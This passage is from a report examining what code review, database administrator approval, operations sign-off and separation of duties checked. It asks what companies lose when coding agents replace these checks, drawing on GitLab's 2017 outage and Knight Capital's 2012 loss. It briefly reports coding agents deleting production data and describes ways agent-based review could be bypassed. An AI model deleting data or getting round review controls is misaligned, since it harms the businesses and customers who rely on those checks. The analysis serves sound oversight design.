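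More worryingly, pull requests with silent reviews contained significantly more late commits, which are edits the author adds after the reviewer has approved. When a pull request had late commits, the approval did not cover everything the team merged.

Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* reports a similar pattern in records from the company's own review product since January 2023. Reviewers approved 46% of merged pull requests without any comment and another 19% with almost no text, most often a version of "LGTM", a thumbs-up or a thank-you. Graphite's total is close to the 64.7% reported by Gön and colleagues only by coincidence, because it also includes these very short remarks.

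In the eight projects Doğan and Tüzün studied, about 35% of merged changes were reviewed by nobody or only by their own author. The share was 4% in Qt, whose guidelines forbid developers to approve their own changes, and 60% in LibreOffice, whose core developers may do so. In the four projects that used Gerrit, 150 of the 492 regular contributors had one reviewer who handled at least half of their changes. Two people who work together that closely may come to share assumptions about the code, which would make each a less independent check on the other.

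*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that Meta requires a review of every change. It also describes developers' frustration at waiting hours or days for someone to approve one or two lines of formatting. People who must approve many such changes have little reason to read each one closely.

### How much a team loses without review

The results on participation suggest that careful review reduced defects, so a team that gives it up may lose more than a count of review comments would indicate. Such a count treats all defects alike, but one of the five security comments in Bacchelli and Bird's sample could have been worth more than all the remarks about naming if it kept customers' data from leaking. The case against review is that reviewers mostly found small errors, many approved changes without comment, and the work took up a large part of the week. Monperrus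 (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, relies partly on the Microsoft studies to argue for ending mandatory human review of routine changes.

On the other reading, review was mostly for sharing knowledge, deterrence and asking about intent, which defect counts don't measure. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, and it is strongest for questions about intent, the second most common subject in a count of real comments. Such a question can stop a change without a bug, such as a new language column that the shop doesn't need.

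Much of the evidence that review spreads knowledge comes from what developers say. Caulo, Scanniello and colleagues noted that surveys and interviews had shown people expected review to spread knowledge, but that nobody had used project records to test whether it improved developers' skills. The rise in useful comments from 33% to 67% does suggest that reviewers learn a part of the system within a few reviews. Human authors also learn from review, but a coding agent that receives a correction may repeat the mistake in its next session unless someone adds the correction to its instructions.

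Deterrence is the hardest to measure, because a developer who writes an extra test before a colleague sees her code leaves no record of why she wrote it. Bacchelli and Bird quote a manager who thought that having to explain code to peers raised its standard, and that this process mattered more than the result. Other managers valued that nobody could change the code secretly. None of these studies compared how carefully the same developers worked with and without a reviewer. A colleague who approves code without reading it catches nothing and learns nothing, but deterrence may survive for a while because the author may not know that he hasn't read it.

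A team's own records are therefore a better guide to its reviews than the averages are. Reviewers who knew the code were better at finding defects, and probably also at asking whether a change made sense. A team can read its last hundred approvals and count how often a reviewer's question or objection altered the change. If that almost never happened, handing the reviews to an agent removes little protection, because the team had already lost most of it. If the engineer who owns the payment code regularly sent changes back, the team would lose far more than the published percentages suggest.

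Some of these losses would show up in defect counts late or not at all. The table therefore pairs each function of review with a sign of its loss a team could watch for. The signs are inferences from what each function did, since none of these studies followed a team that stopped reviewing code.

| Function of review | Evidence before coding agents | Sign of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | 14% of comments in Bacchelli and Bird's sample, mostly small logic errors; up to five more defects in components with low participation (McIntosh and colleagues) | Seeded defects reach the shared code; more failures come from cases that nobody considered |
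| Keeping code readable | At least half of comments (Czerwonka and colleagues); little or no link between reviewing habits and code structure (*Do code reviews lead to fewer code smells?*) | Small changes take longer than they used to; the same logic appears in several places |
| Questioning the purpose | Second most common subject of comments (Bacchelli and Bird) | The team removes features soon after building them; nobody can say who needed a change |
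| Spreading knowledge | Useful comments rise from 33% to about 67% by a reviewer's third review (Czerwonka and colleagues); otherwise mainly surveys and interviews | Only one person, or nobody, can explain a component without first asking an agent |
| Keeping the team informed | Authors at Microsoft copied the whole team into reviews (Bacchelli and Bird) | Engineers learn about a change from an outage; two people build the same thing |
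| Deterring careless work | Statements by managers; no measurements | Pull requests grow, while descriptions and tests become thinner |
| Recording reasons | Developers value descriptions for this (Pirouzkhah and colleagues); engineers use old reviews to trace technical decisions (Google's *Critique*) | The history shows what changed in a file but not why |
| Refusing a change | 4% of changes without independent review where the rules forbid self-approval, 60% where they allow it (Doğan and Tüzün) | Months pass without a rejected or substantially revised pull request |

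## What a database administrator's approval checked

A team that merges bad code can revert the commit and run the old version again, but this doesn't restore lost data. Restoring yesterday's copy of a database erases the orders customers placed today. Reversing a migration, or change to the database's structure, doesn't restore data either. GitLab, a code-hosting service, runs an automated job that tests whether each migration is reversible, according to its *Database Review Guidelines*, but reversing the deletion of a column only adds an empty column. For migrations that delete data, the guidelines therefore also require the author to explain how GitLab could recover the deleted records.

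A database is also harder to change in stages. The shop can release new email code to 1% of its servers first, but all its servers share one customer table, so one bad statement can block or damage it for every customer.

### Locks and table rewrites

Suppose nobody noticed that the shop's new language column accepts any text. Some years later, the customer table has 200 million rows, and the column contains "Polish", "polski" and "PL". A developer wants to replace it with a column of standard language codes. The shop uses PostgreSQL, an open-source database, and the table receives 500 queries a second.

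The DBA would first ask what the migration locks. Most changes to a table's structure need what PostgreSQL calls an ACCESS EXCLUSIVE lock, as PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE*, the manual page for the command, explains. It is the only type of lock that shuts out ordinary reads. Adding an empty column needs the lock for only a few milliseconds, but the wait for the lock can stop the whole shop. Samokhvalov (2021), in *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this*, demonstrates the problem with three database sessions. In the shop, it would unfold like this:

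1. A sales report opens a transaction (a group of commands that succeed or fail together) and reads the customer table. PostgreSQL keeps the report's read lock until the transaction ends, even if the report is idle.
2. The migration tries to add the column. It can't get its lock while the report holds one, so it waits.
3. Every later query on the table, including a plain read, queues behind the waiting migration.

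If the report takes another 30 seconds, 15,000 queries pile up, though the shop would probably run out of database connections before then. Neither the report nor the migration contains a mistake, and a code reviewer would see one correct line.

DBAs did not reliably catch this. Samokhvalov had worked with PostgreSQL for more than ten years before learning it, and has seen it surprise experienced engineers on dozens of projects. The remedy is to set lock_timeout, which cancels the migration if it can't get its lock within, say, 50 milliseconds, and to have a script retry it. At 500 queries a second, each failed attempt briefly delays about 25 queries. Samokhvalov also recommends pausing between attempts. A thousand attempts in a row cover only 50 seconds, but with one-second pauses they cover about 17.5 minutes, which gives a long-running report time to finish.

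The administrator next checks whether the command rewrites the table. The developer could have converted the old column in place with a single command instead of adding a new one. PostgreSQL would then rewrite all 200 million rows and rebuild the indexes, temporarily using up to twice the disk space, and no other query could use the table until it finished. The timeout wouldn't prevent this, because it limits only the wait for the lock. *All your GUCs in a row*, a blog post about PostgreSQL's settings, describes a change of column type that gets its lock in under a millisecond and then holds it for an hour.

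Which commands rewrite the table also depends on the PostgreSQL version. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, once measured about 1 millisecond to add a column without a default value and about 12 seconds to add one with a default. Since version 11, PostgreSQL has stored a constant default once instead of writing it to every row, so both are now fast. A DBA or an agent working from old advice would take unnecessary precautions.

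### Query plans and the running application

A query plan is the sequence of steps the database follows to find the rows that match a query. If the shop's newsletter code queries all Polish-speaking customers and the new column has no index, PostgreSQL has to read all 200 million rows. On a developer's laptop with a thousand test customers, the same query seems instant.

GitLab requires developers to attach a query plan for every new or changed query, based on enough data to be realistic. Its general target is under 100 milliseconds per query. Developers can get these plans from their own clones of the production database, according to GitLab's *Database Reviewer Guidelines*. A database reviewer checks the change first, then a database maintainer gives final approval.

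Query plans can also get worse when nobody has changed a query. GitLab's incident record *2020-10-24* (2020) describes a 69-minute outage that began after GitLab turned on automatic index rebuilding. Rebuilding one table's index changed the statistics PostgreSQL uses to choose query plans, and queries on that table became much slower. Staff fixed the problem by recalculating the statistics manually.

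The DBA also has to consider which versions of the application are running. Old and new code run side by side during a release, and the old code fails if a column it uses is deleted. At GitLab, each running process keeps the list of the table's columns from when it started, so removing every mention of the column from the code isn't enough. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations* therefore spreads a deletion over three releases. The first makes the application ignore the column, the second deletes the column, and the third removes the instruction to ignore it. *Update "Avoiding downtime in migrations" docs* records that GitLab expanded its explanation of this rule after a production incident.

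### Batch size and replication lag

The shop still has to fill in the new column for existing customers, a step engineers call a backfill. A single command could update all 200 million rows, but PostgreSQL would keep each updated row locked until the command finished. A customer who wanted to change her address might wait more than an hour, and a failure near the end would undo all the work. If the shop updates the rows in batches instead, PostgreSQL releases the locks after each batch. *How to add a column*, a PostgreSQL guide, recommends that no batch in a web or mobile application take longer than one or two seconds.

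A backfill's speed also affects the replica, a second server that continuously copies changes from the main server, the primary. If the backfill changes rows faster than the replica can copy them, the replica falls behind. This delay is called replication lag. Pages that read from the replica then show old data, and the replica is a poorer substitute if the primary fails.

Running 20,000 batches of 10,000 rows back to back takes 100 minutes at 0.3 seconds per batch. In one example in GitLab's *Batched background migrations*, a batch starts every two minutes, and at that pace the backfill would take about four weeks. GitLab's software can shorten this by enlarging the batches when they run well. It also pauses a backfill for ten minutes when the database shows signs of strain, which GitLab added after backfills had caused incidents. GitLab still tells developers to "discuss the numbers with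 a database specialist", because a backfill may burden the database more than they expect.

### The safe version of the migration

With these checks in place, the developer's one-line conversion becomes a sequence of small steps:

1. Add the new column, empty, with a short lock timeout and repeated attempts.
2. Install a trigger, a small program inside the database that fills the new column whenever a customer's row is added or changed. Without it, the backfill would miss changes made while it runs.
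3. Backfill the existing rows in batches of 10,000, and pause if the replica falls behind.
4. Add a rule that only the four languages with email templates are valid. PostgreSQL can apply the rule to new entries at once and check the existing rows afterwards without blocking updates.
5. Build any index the new queries need, using the option that lets customers keep updating the table, and check the query plans.
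6. Release code that reads the new column but still writes to both, so that the team can go back to the old code without losing recent choices.
7. In later releases, stop using the old column, remove the trigger and then delete the column.

The shop can stop after any of the first six steps without losing data. The last step, deleting the column, is quick because PostgreSQL only hides the column at first, but no ordinary command restores its contents.

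### Permissions and backups

Before anyone runs these commands, the DBA has to decide which account will run them and what else that account can do. Under PostgreSQL's ordinary permissions, only a table's owner can add a column, and the owner can also delete the whole table. A company that wants to let an agent add columns but not delete tables needs a tool between the agent and the database. Changing permissions is itself risky. McCurdy points out that a change to a database's permissions triggered the November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites.

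The last check is for a backup that someone has successfully restored. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what happened when the company lacked one on 31 January 2017.

That evening, the load on GitLab's database rose sharply, partly because of spam and partly because a job was deleting an employee's account after a troll had reported it for abuse. The replica fell so far behind that the primary discarded changes the replica still needed. Engineers had to rebuild the replica by emptying its data directory and copying the database from the primary. The copying program hung without a useful message. One engineer thought files from earlier attempts might be in the way and tried to empty the replica's directory again, but emptied the primary's by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. A colleague who was not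 there that evening knew that the program normally waits silently, but GitLab's instructions did not mention it.

GitLab then found that its recovery procedures did not work as planned:

- The daily backups did not exist. The backup program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6, so every run failed. The program sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.
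- GitLab had not switched on disk snapshots for the database servers, because it assumed that the other backups were enough.
- The replica was empty, since the engineers had been rebuilding it.

GitLab restored a copy of the production database that an engineer happened to have made for a test about six hours earlier. The next most recent copy was almost 24 hours old. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test servers had slow disks. GitLab lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. Nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for doing so. The assumption about disk snapshots resembles the misplaced trust in a second O-ring before the Challenger launch.

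GitLab's accident happened during a manual repair, so it is weak evidence about the value of having a database administrator approve migrations. It shows that skilled people also delete production data, as coding agents later did at the software company PocketOS and on the programming platform Replit. Nizri (2026), in *Top 5 examples of how things fall down at the database layer*, argues that experienced engineers hesitate before running a destructive command and agents do not. However, Nizri has a commercial interest as head of DBmaestro, and GitLab's engineer hesitated too late. A tested backup would have limited the damage whether a person or an agent ran the command. Afterwards, GitLab planned to automate restoration tests and assign an owner for the safety of its data. It focused on recovery rather than banning particular commands, because there would still be many other ways to lose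 data.

### What tools took over

*Automating MySQL schema migrations with GitHub Actions and more* (GitHub, 2020) describes how GitHub automated its own migrations. GitHub ran about two migrations a day on MySQL, another widely used database. Before the automation, a database engineer compared the old and new structures, wrote or checked the commands, found the right servers, chose a time, watched the migration and told the developer when it had finished. This took at least several hours a week and sometimes hours a day. The team kept track of unfinished migrations "in our heads".

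The new tools write the commands, find the servers, queue and run the migrations, and report progress on the pull request, but GitHub kept human approval. Another developer and the database team review each change. For GitHub's oldest application, a group that knows how its database has developed also reviews each change.

One of GitHub's rules protects data even when every reviewer wrongly approves a deletion. When a developer asks to delete a table, the tool renames it first and deletes it a few days later. If something breaks in the meantime, the team can restore the old name at once. This protects data better than another approval would, although a few days is too short to reveal that a quarterly report depends on the table.

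Other tools address the lock problem. GitLab's migrations retry by default when they can't get a lock, and so does pgroll, a PostgreSQL migration tool, according to Xata's *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue*. pganalyze, a monitoring software company, recommends strong_migrations, a program that checks migrations for dangerous commands before they run. Since the lock problem surprised so many experts, a company is safer putting these rules in a tool than relying on a DBA to remember them. An agent can follow the rules too, and the tool still applies them if the agent doesn't.

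### What stayed in the specialist's head

Checking for undocumented dependencies is harder to automate. PostgreSQL returns an error if a command would delete a column that a view (a stored query) depends on, unless the command includes the word CASCADE, which deletes the view as well. An agent trying to fix the error could add CASCADE. The database has no record of the accounting department's nightly export, because the script runs elsewhere and only reads the table.

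Tools now handle part of the timing of database changes. *Introducing gh-ost* presents GitHub's tool for altering large tables, which slows down when the database is busy. The tool let GitHub migrate its busiest tables at peak hours, whereas engineers had previously watched some migrations until 3 a.m. But such a tool responds to current load and has no information about upcoming events such as a sale. At GitLab, people still handle planned events. *Switchover Patroni leader for the gprd CI and Main clusters* (2024), GitLab's plan for moving the database to another primary server, has staff turn off background migrations by hand and notify the database team.

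Specialists also know which readings are normal. The day after GitLab's accident, a PostgreSQL expert wrote in EDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017) that a replication lag of 4 GB is sometimes normal and should not have caused major concern. A monitoring tool can report the lag, but somebody has to decide whether it justifies a risky repair late at night.

A company should therefore test the technical and local knowledge of an agent that replaces a DBA separately. It can test technical knowledge by giving the agent migrations with seeded defects, such as a missing lock timeout, and local knowledge by asking about past failures, other teams' scripts and the business calendar. The agent can't have local knowledge that nobody has written down, so the company should record it before the DBA leaves. The signs of loss in the table are again inferences.

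| Function | What a tool can enforce | What takes local knowledge | Sign of its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing lock queues | Short timeouts and retries | Which reports hold transactions open | The whole site freezes briefly during migrations |
| Avoiding table rewrites | Blocking commands that rewrite large tables | Which small tables will soon be large | A migration that took seconds in testing runs for an hour |
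| Checking query plans | Requiring plans from a production-sized copy | How the data will grow | Pages slow down days or weeks after a release |
| Keeping the application compatible | Spreading deletions over several releases | Scripts and exports outside the shared code | Errors during releases; another team's job fails overnight |
| Limiting batch size and replication lag | Pausing when the database is under strain | Which readings are normal | Customers see old data while a backfill runs |
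| Restricting permissions | Separate accounts for migrations | Who really needs access | Nobody can list the accounts that could delete a table |
| Ensuring recovery | Scheduled test restorations with an alarm | How much data the business can afford to lose | Nobody knows the date of the last successful restoration |
| Choosing the time | Queues and fixed quiet periods | Sales, year-end accounts and planned maintenance | Migrations coincide with the busiest days |
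| Questioning the design | Requiring a stated purpose | What other systems already store | Duplicate columns that disagree with each other |

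## What operations sign-off and separation of duties checked

Before agreeing to a release, operations staff looked for ways it could take the shop down, even if its migration was safe for the customer table. Suppose the new account page asks all customers to choose a language on their next visit, and the shop releases it on the morning of its biggest sale. The code and the database are both correct, but the servers can't handle the extra requests. Operations staff also had a personal reason to look for such problems, since a failure would wake them at night.

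### Questions before a launch

In 2004, Google created a small full-time team of launch coordination engineers, who audited new products and features and signed off the ones they considered safe. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, lists the questions they asked, and Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* explains how they used the checklist.

They asked how much traffic a launch would bring and whether a press release or advertisement would accompany it. Some products drew up to 15 times the traffic Google had first estimated. It is hard to tell from code how a service will behave when overloaded. One Google service recorded debugging information whenever a server behind it returned an error, which took more work than handling a normal reply. As the load grew, errors multiplied and the service spent more of its time recording them, until it stopped entirely.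 Google therefore required load tests, which simulate heavy traffic, for most launches.

Operations staff also had to be sure they would notice a failure. The checklist covers alerts and "monitoring the monitoring". An order email in the wrong language causes no server error, so the shop would also need to track how many emails it sends in each language.

They also needed a way to reverse the change. Several Google products use feature flags, switches that turn new behaviour on or off without another release. With a flag, the shop could return every customer to English emails within seconds. Flags also make staged rollouts easier, because the team can turn a feature on for 1% to 10% of users before extending it to more. When Google installs new server software, it starts with a few machines, called canaries. Its tools monitor the canaries for a while and automatically restore the old version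 if problems appear.

The checklist's entry on timing lists hard deadlines, external events and "Mondays or Fridays". Finally, somebody had to be able to handle a failure. Google asked teams to document every manual process before launch so that any team member could carry it out in an emergency. It counted any irreplaceable person as a single point of failure.

Google's engineers used an almost trivial checklist instead of the full one if a feature needed no new server programs and raised traffic by less than 10%. By 2008, 30% of reviews qualified, and the shop's language change probably would too. The engineers also tried to keep the full list short. Anyone adding a question had to justify it, ideally with an earlier launch disaster, and for a time also needed a vice president's approval. Even so, by 2009 launching a small new service at Google was notoriously difficult.

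*Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017) reports that Google later turned the checklist into a self-service tool. An agent could fill in such a form too, but the reviewer has to know which answers to distrust. New launch engineers needed about six months of training to understand what lay behind the questions. GitLab, for example, could have answered "yes" to a question about daily backups until the night it needed one and discovered that they had been failing.

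### Approval by the people who will run the service

A launch review covers one event. For important services, Google also holds a production readiness review before its site reliability engineers, the specialists who run its live systems, take over a service. According to Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, one to three of these engineers usually study the service's design and recent incidents and compare the service with a checklist. Among other things, they check whether an update would affect too much of the system at once and whether every failure that users can see is monitored, with suitable alerts. The engineers negotiate improvements with the developers, train the rest of their team and then take over gradually, with the developers available to help.

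This typically took two or three engineers six to nine months. Because it took so long, Google began involving the engineers during design and building the usual fixes into shared software, so that a new service would meet many of the requirements from the start.

Developers keep running a service until the operations reviewers are satisfied with it. The reviewers have a strong incentive to be thorough because they will have to repair whatever they overlook. A company can easily lose this implicit check when an agent approves releases. The agent can answer every item on the checklist, but the engineer on call may first learn of the release from an alarm. A company can keep part of the incentive by requiring that engineer to accept the release beforehand.

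### Change advisory boards

Many large companies used a change advisory board, a group from outside the development team that meets to approve or reject proposed changes. Members usually work from a form that describes the change, its risks, its date and the plan for reversing it.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, examined how such boards decide by analysing more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to live systems in 2019. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes, and that some had rejected none. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports the FCA's suggestion that boards may act less as a safety check than as "flight control". That still has some value, because a board that knows nothing about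 order emails may notice that the shop plans to release them during the payment provider's maintenance.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless. According to Pinsent Masons' summary, only 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, so even a faultless board would have approved most of the changes it reviewed. Teams may also prepare more carefully when they expect questions. But only 1.5% of emergency changes, which often skip the usual assurance, led to incidents. The FCA thought people might be more alert to risk in an emergency. Emergency changes may also be smaller, so the comparison can't isolate the board's effect.

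### Knight Capital's missed server

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The release changed SMARS, software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Knight wrote new code for it to take part in a programme for small investors that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and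 never retested the function. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if activated. This defect remained a latent failure, in Reason's sense, for seven years.

1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required it.
2. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
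3. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg.
4. Engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven correct servers, so the flag activated Power Peg there as well.
5. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

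The SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented this. A second technician checking each of the eight servers would very probably have found the old code. A code reviewer might have objected to reusing the flag, but the new code worked. A change advisory board would have met before the technician made the mistake, so it could only have asked who would check the installation.

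Comparing eight servers takes no judgement, and a script or an agent could do it more reliably than a person. But the check has to use a separate list of servers from the deployment script. If both read the same list and it names only seven servers, both will report success and the eighth will go unchecked.

Knight also had two of the protections that operations staff ask for, a staged rollout and a way to reverse the change, and neither worked. It installed the code in stages, but the exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August, so the early stages received no real orders of the new kind. A staged rollout protects customers only if each stage handles the kind of work that could fail. Reversing the change made matters worse because the old code was no longer safe with the new orders. An automatic rollback would have caused the same problem sooner. Knight needed to disconnect SMARS from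 the market, but its staff had no guidance on when to do that.

A limit on losses would have worked even if nobody understood the fault. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop trading. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost at once. Instead, managers watched a growing number on a screen that had no alarm and didn't show the limit. The double-check was the easiest way to prevent this accident, but an automatic stop would also have protected against many others.

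The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, but the case was the agency's first use of a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### The evidence against outside approval

The strongest case against formal sign-off comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, almost 1,000 people answered a survey about how their organisations approve and release software. DORA sorted them into performance groups by four measures: how often they release, how long a finished change takes to reach production, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and the share of releases that cause an outage or need urgent repair or reversal (the change failure rate).

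Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change failure rate. Its data instead supported the explanation that approvals slow releases, so changes accumulate into larger batches, which fail more often. The 2018 book *Accelerate* calls outside approval worse than no approval process, in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

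Some of the 2.6-fold difference follows from how DORA defined the groups, because two of the four measures are about speed and waiting for a board takes time. The survey also recorded each organisation only once, so it can't show whether the approvals or the failures came first. DORA says that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. Respondents reported their own results, and DORA recruited them through its contacts, social media and word of mouth, which probably limited the sample to people familiar with its approach to software delivery. The report also contradicts itself about a 2014 survey. It describes heavy approval processes as "negatively correlated" with change failure rates, which would mean fewer failures, but in the next paragraph it cites the same survey as consistent with finding no benefit.

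Releasing changes in batches raises the failure rate partly because of how the rate is calculated. Suppose a team makes 100 changes and one is bad. If it releases them separately, one release fails and the failure rate is 1%. If it releases them in five batches of 20, one batch fails and the rate is 20%, although customers encounter the same bad change. Batches do cause difficulties, since engineers have to find the bad change among 20 and the changes can interact, but the failure rate exaggerates them.

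The more serious limit for irreversible changes is that a change failure rate counts all failures equally. Knight's release would count the same as a broken help page. A board could prevent one catastrophe in ten years without visibly changing the rate.

The FCA's review avoids some of these problems because it used records of actual changes, but it too found only correlations. Firms that released more often had higher success rates, in line with DORA's results. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old also had proportionally fewer incidents, so the review supports frequent releases but not removing oversight.

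DORA also agrees that nobody should control a change from beginning to end. It proposes that a colleague approve each change during code review, with automated tests and monitoring to catch what the colleague misses. Its findings are a good reason to question a weekly board, but they give little support for letting agents release changes with no second person involved. More recent data support the same conclusion. Google Cloud (2025) reports from that year's DORA survey that teams using more AI had less stable releases, and that a larger volume of changes leads to instability where tests, version control and feedback are weak.

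### Committee, colleague or automatic gate

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* points out that board members may be too far from a change to understand what it will do. They depend on what the author writes on the form, so they will probably inherit any misunderstanding the author has of the system. They also review many changes in one meeting. If they give a spelling correction and a new payment system the same few minutes, they have little attention left for the payment system.

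A colleague who works on the email code can open it, run it and ask why it ignores the language stored in billing, whereas board members usually see only the form. Czerwonka and colleagues found that reviewers comment more usefully on code they already know.

An automatic rollout gate, which widens a release only while chosen measurements stay within limits, has the different advantage of needing no prediction, because it tests the change on real customers. If order emails fail for the first 1% of customers, the gate stops the release before it reaches the other 99%. It checks every release the same way, at any hour. It works well when a fault appears quickly, shows up in a measurement and can be reversed. It would miss a fault in the shop's yearly accounts, and it can't recall an email or restore a deleted column. Knight's experience shows that somebody also has to test the reversal itself.

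The board is still useful where teams need to coordinate. DORA would keep it for notifying teams, improving the process and deciding trade-offs between speed and business risk. The shop could let a gate release ordinary changes, have the table's owners approve deletions, and hold a short meeting to review the calendar.

### Rules that require independent approval

Separation of duties protects against dishonesty as well as error, and several laws and standards require some companies to use it in some form.

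The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the managers of companies listed in the United States responsible for an "adequate internal control structure" for financial reporting, which they must assess every year. If a developer could secretly change the program that calculates revenue, the accounts would be unreliable, so auditors test who can alter such programs and who authorised each change. The Act doesn't mention code review, but requiring a second person's approval is a common way for a company to convince its auditor that its controls work.

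PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, is more specific. If a company manually reviews its own software before release, the reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author", in the wording reproduced by WithPCI, and management must also approve the change. Someone formally responsible for releases can give management's approval if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. However, the standard allows code reviews to be manual, automated or both, according to another WithPCI page. A company could therefore have a program review the code, and the rule about other individuals would not apply. Under a separate requirement, the company would still need documented approval by authorised parties before changing a production system.

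The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use. Under control AC-5, an organisation must identify the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and set access rights to support that separation. CM-3 requires it to review proposed changes, "approve or disapprove" them after considering their security effects, and keep records. The organisation decides which duties to separate and which changes to control.

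A newer law, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (also known as DORA), requires financial firms to segregate duties and keep comprehensive records when managing technology changes. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026), written for Malta's financial regulator, explains these requirements.

SLSA, a voluntary framework for protecting software against tampering, has the most exact definition. At the highest level of its Source requirements, "two or more trusted persons" must agree to each change to a protected branch. They must also approve the final version, so commits added after an earlier approval, like those Gön and colleagues found, would need approval too.

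### Whether an agent can be the second party

Under SLSA, an agent can't be the second party, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. If an agent submits a change under its own account and one engineer approves it, only one trusted person has taken part, and the highest level requires two. SLSA lets an organisation give a permanent exception to a "trusted robot", such as a program that moves code between repositories or updates dependencies. A single person must not be able to influence the robot's identity or code alone. A general coding agent fits this description badly if any developer can rewrite its instructions.

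The other rules leave more room for using an agent. PCI DSS refers to individuals when it describes manual review, but it also accepts automated review, which gives a company an argument for using an agent. According to PCI SSC's *Just Published*, the current version, 4.0.1, added and removed no requirements, so the wording dates from the 2022 edition, before coding agents were widely used. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor the two NIST controls explicitly forbid software from approving a change. A company that wants to rely on an agent should get its auditor's agreement beforehand, since the auditor will judge whether the control works.

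A practical test of separation of duties, however the rule is worded, is whether one person could get a harmful change into production without anyone else's agreement. A developer could do so if they direct the agent that writes the code and can also edit the instructions of the agent that reviews it, even though the change history shows two accounts. To pass the test, the company has to give someone else control of the reviewing agent, use separate credentials, and prevent the developer from switching the review off. These measures would stop one person from acting alone, but they wouldn't show that the agent notices errors.

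Igor Ganapolsky, who maintains a tool that blocks dangerous actions by agents, argues in *You automated away the human approval step in CI/CD* that human approval was valuable because no risky action could happen without it, not because the approver was intelligent. That is true of the double-check missing at Knight, which any reliable script could have replaced, but not of the decision to postpone a release because of a sale, which takes knowledge of the business. The payment card standard includes both qualities in its stated objective for manual review, a process that "cannot be bypassed and is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities".

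An agent also can't be held accountable for its decision. After Knight's failure, the SEC penalised the company. The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply. Knight's chief executive had instead certified only that the company had "processes" to comply, and the SEC treated this as a violation even though the drafting error was unintentional. If an agent had approved the installation, the company and its chief executive would have had the same duties. Inside a company, responsibility is easier to lose track of. Engineers in CodeRabbit's survey disagreed about who was accountable for a change that only agents had reviewed. A company can settle this by making a named person accountable for each type of release and giving that person the power to stop it. That person adds a check, however, only if they have time to examine the releases.

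As in the earlier tables, the signs of loss are inferences.

| Function | What can take it over | Sign of its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking capacity | Load tests, with somebody who knows about planned promotions | The site slows down whenever marketing sends a newsletter |
| Checking monitoring | A rule that blocks releases without alerts, and deliberate failures to test them | Customers report faults before the alarms do |
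| Ensuring reversal | Feature flags and rehearsed rollbacks | Nobody has tried the rollback with current data; a reversal causes a second outage |
| Limiting the first stage | An automatic gate that watches real traffic | Faults reach all customers at once; early stages handle too little traffic to reveal anything |
| Choosing the time | A shared calendar that the release system obeys | Releases coincide with sales, holidays or another team's maintenance |
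| Confirming the installation | A script with its own list of servers | Servers run different versions without anyone knowing |
| Providing an owner | An engineer on call who accepts the release beforehand | The person who receives the alarm has never heard of the change |
| Limiting losses | Automatic stops on spending, deletions or messages | Staff watch a number rise and have to find out who may switch the system off |
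| Coordinating teams | Automatic notices and a short meeting for conflicts | Two changes that were safe separately cause an outage together |
| Preventing one person from acting alone | Separate accounts and a reviewer that the author can't alter | One developer can edit the code, the reviewing agent's instructions and the release rules |
| Assigning responsibility | A named person with the time and power to refuse | After a failure, the approval leads back only to an agent's account |

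## What published accidents with AI agents show about missing checks

An accident with an agent is evidence of a lost check only if the action would once have needed somebody's approval, the organisation had a person to give it, and that person would probably have refused. Journalists and the people involved have described five accidents between July 2025 and April 2026 in enough detail to test them against these conditions.

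### Three deletions at small organisations

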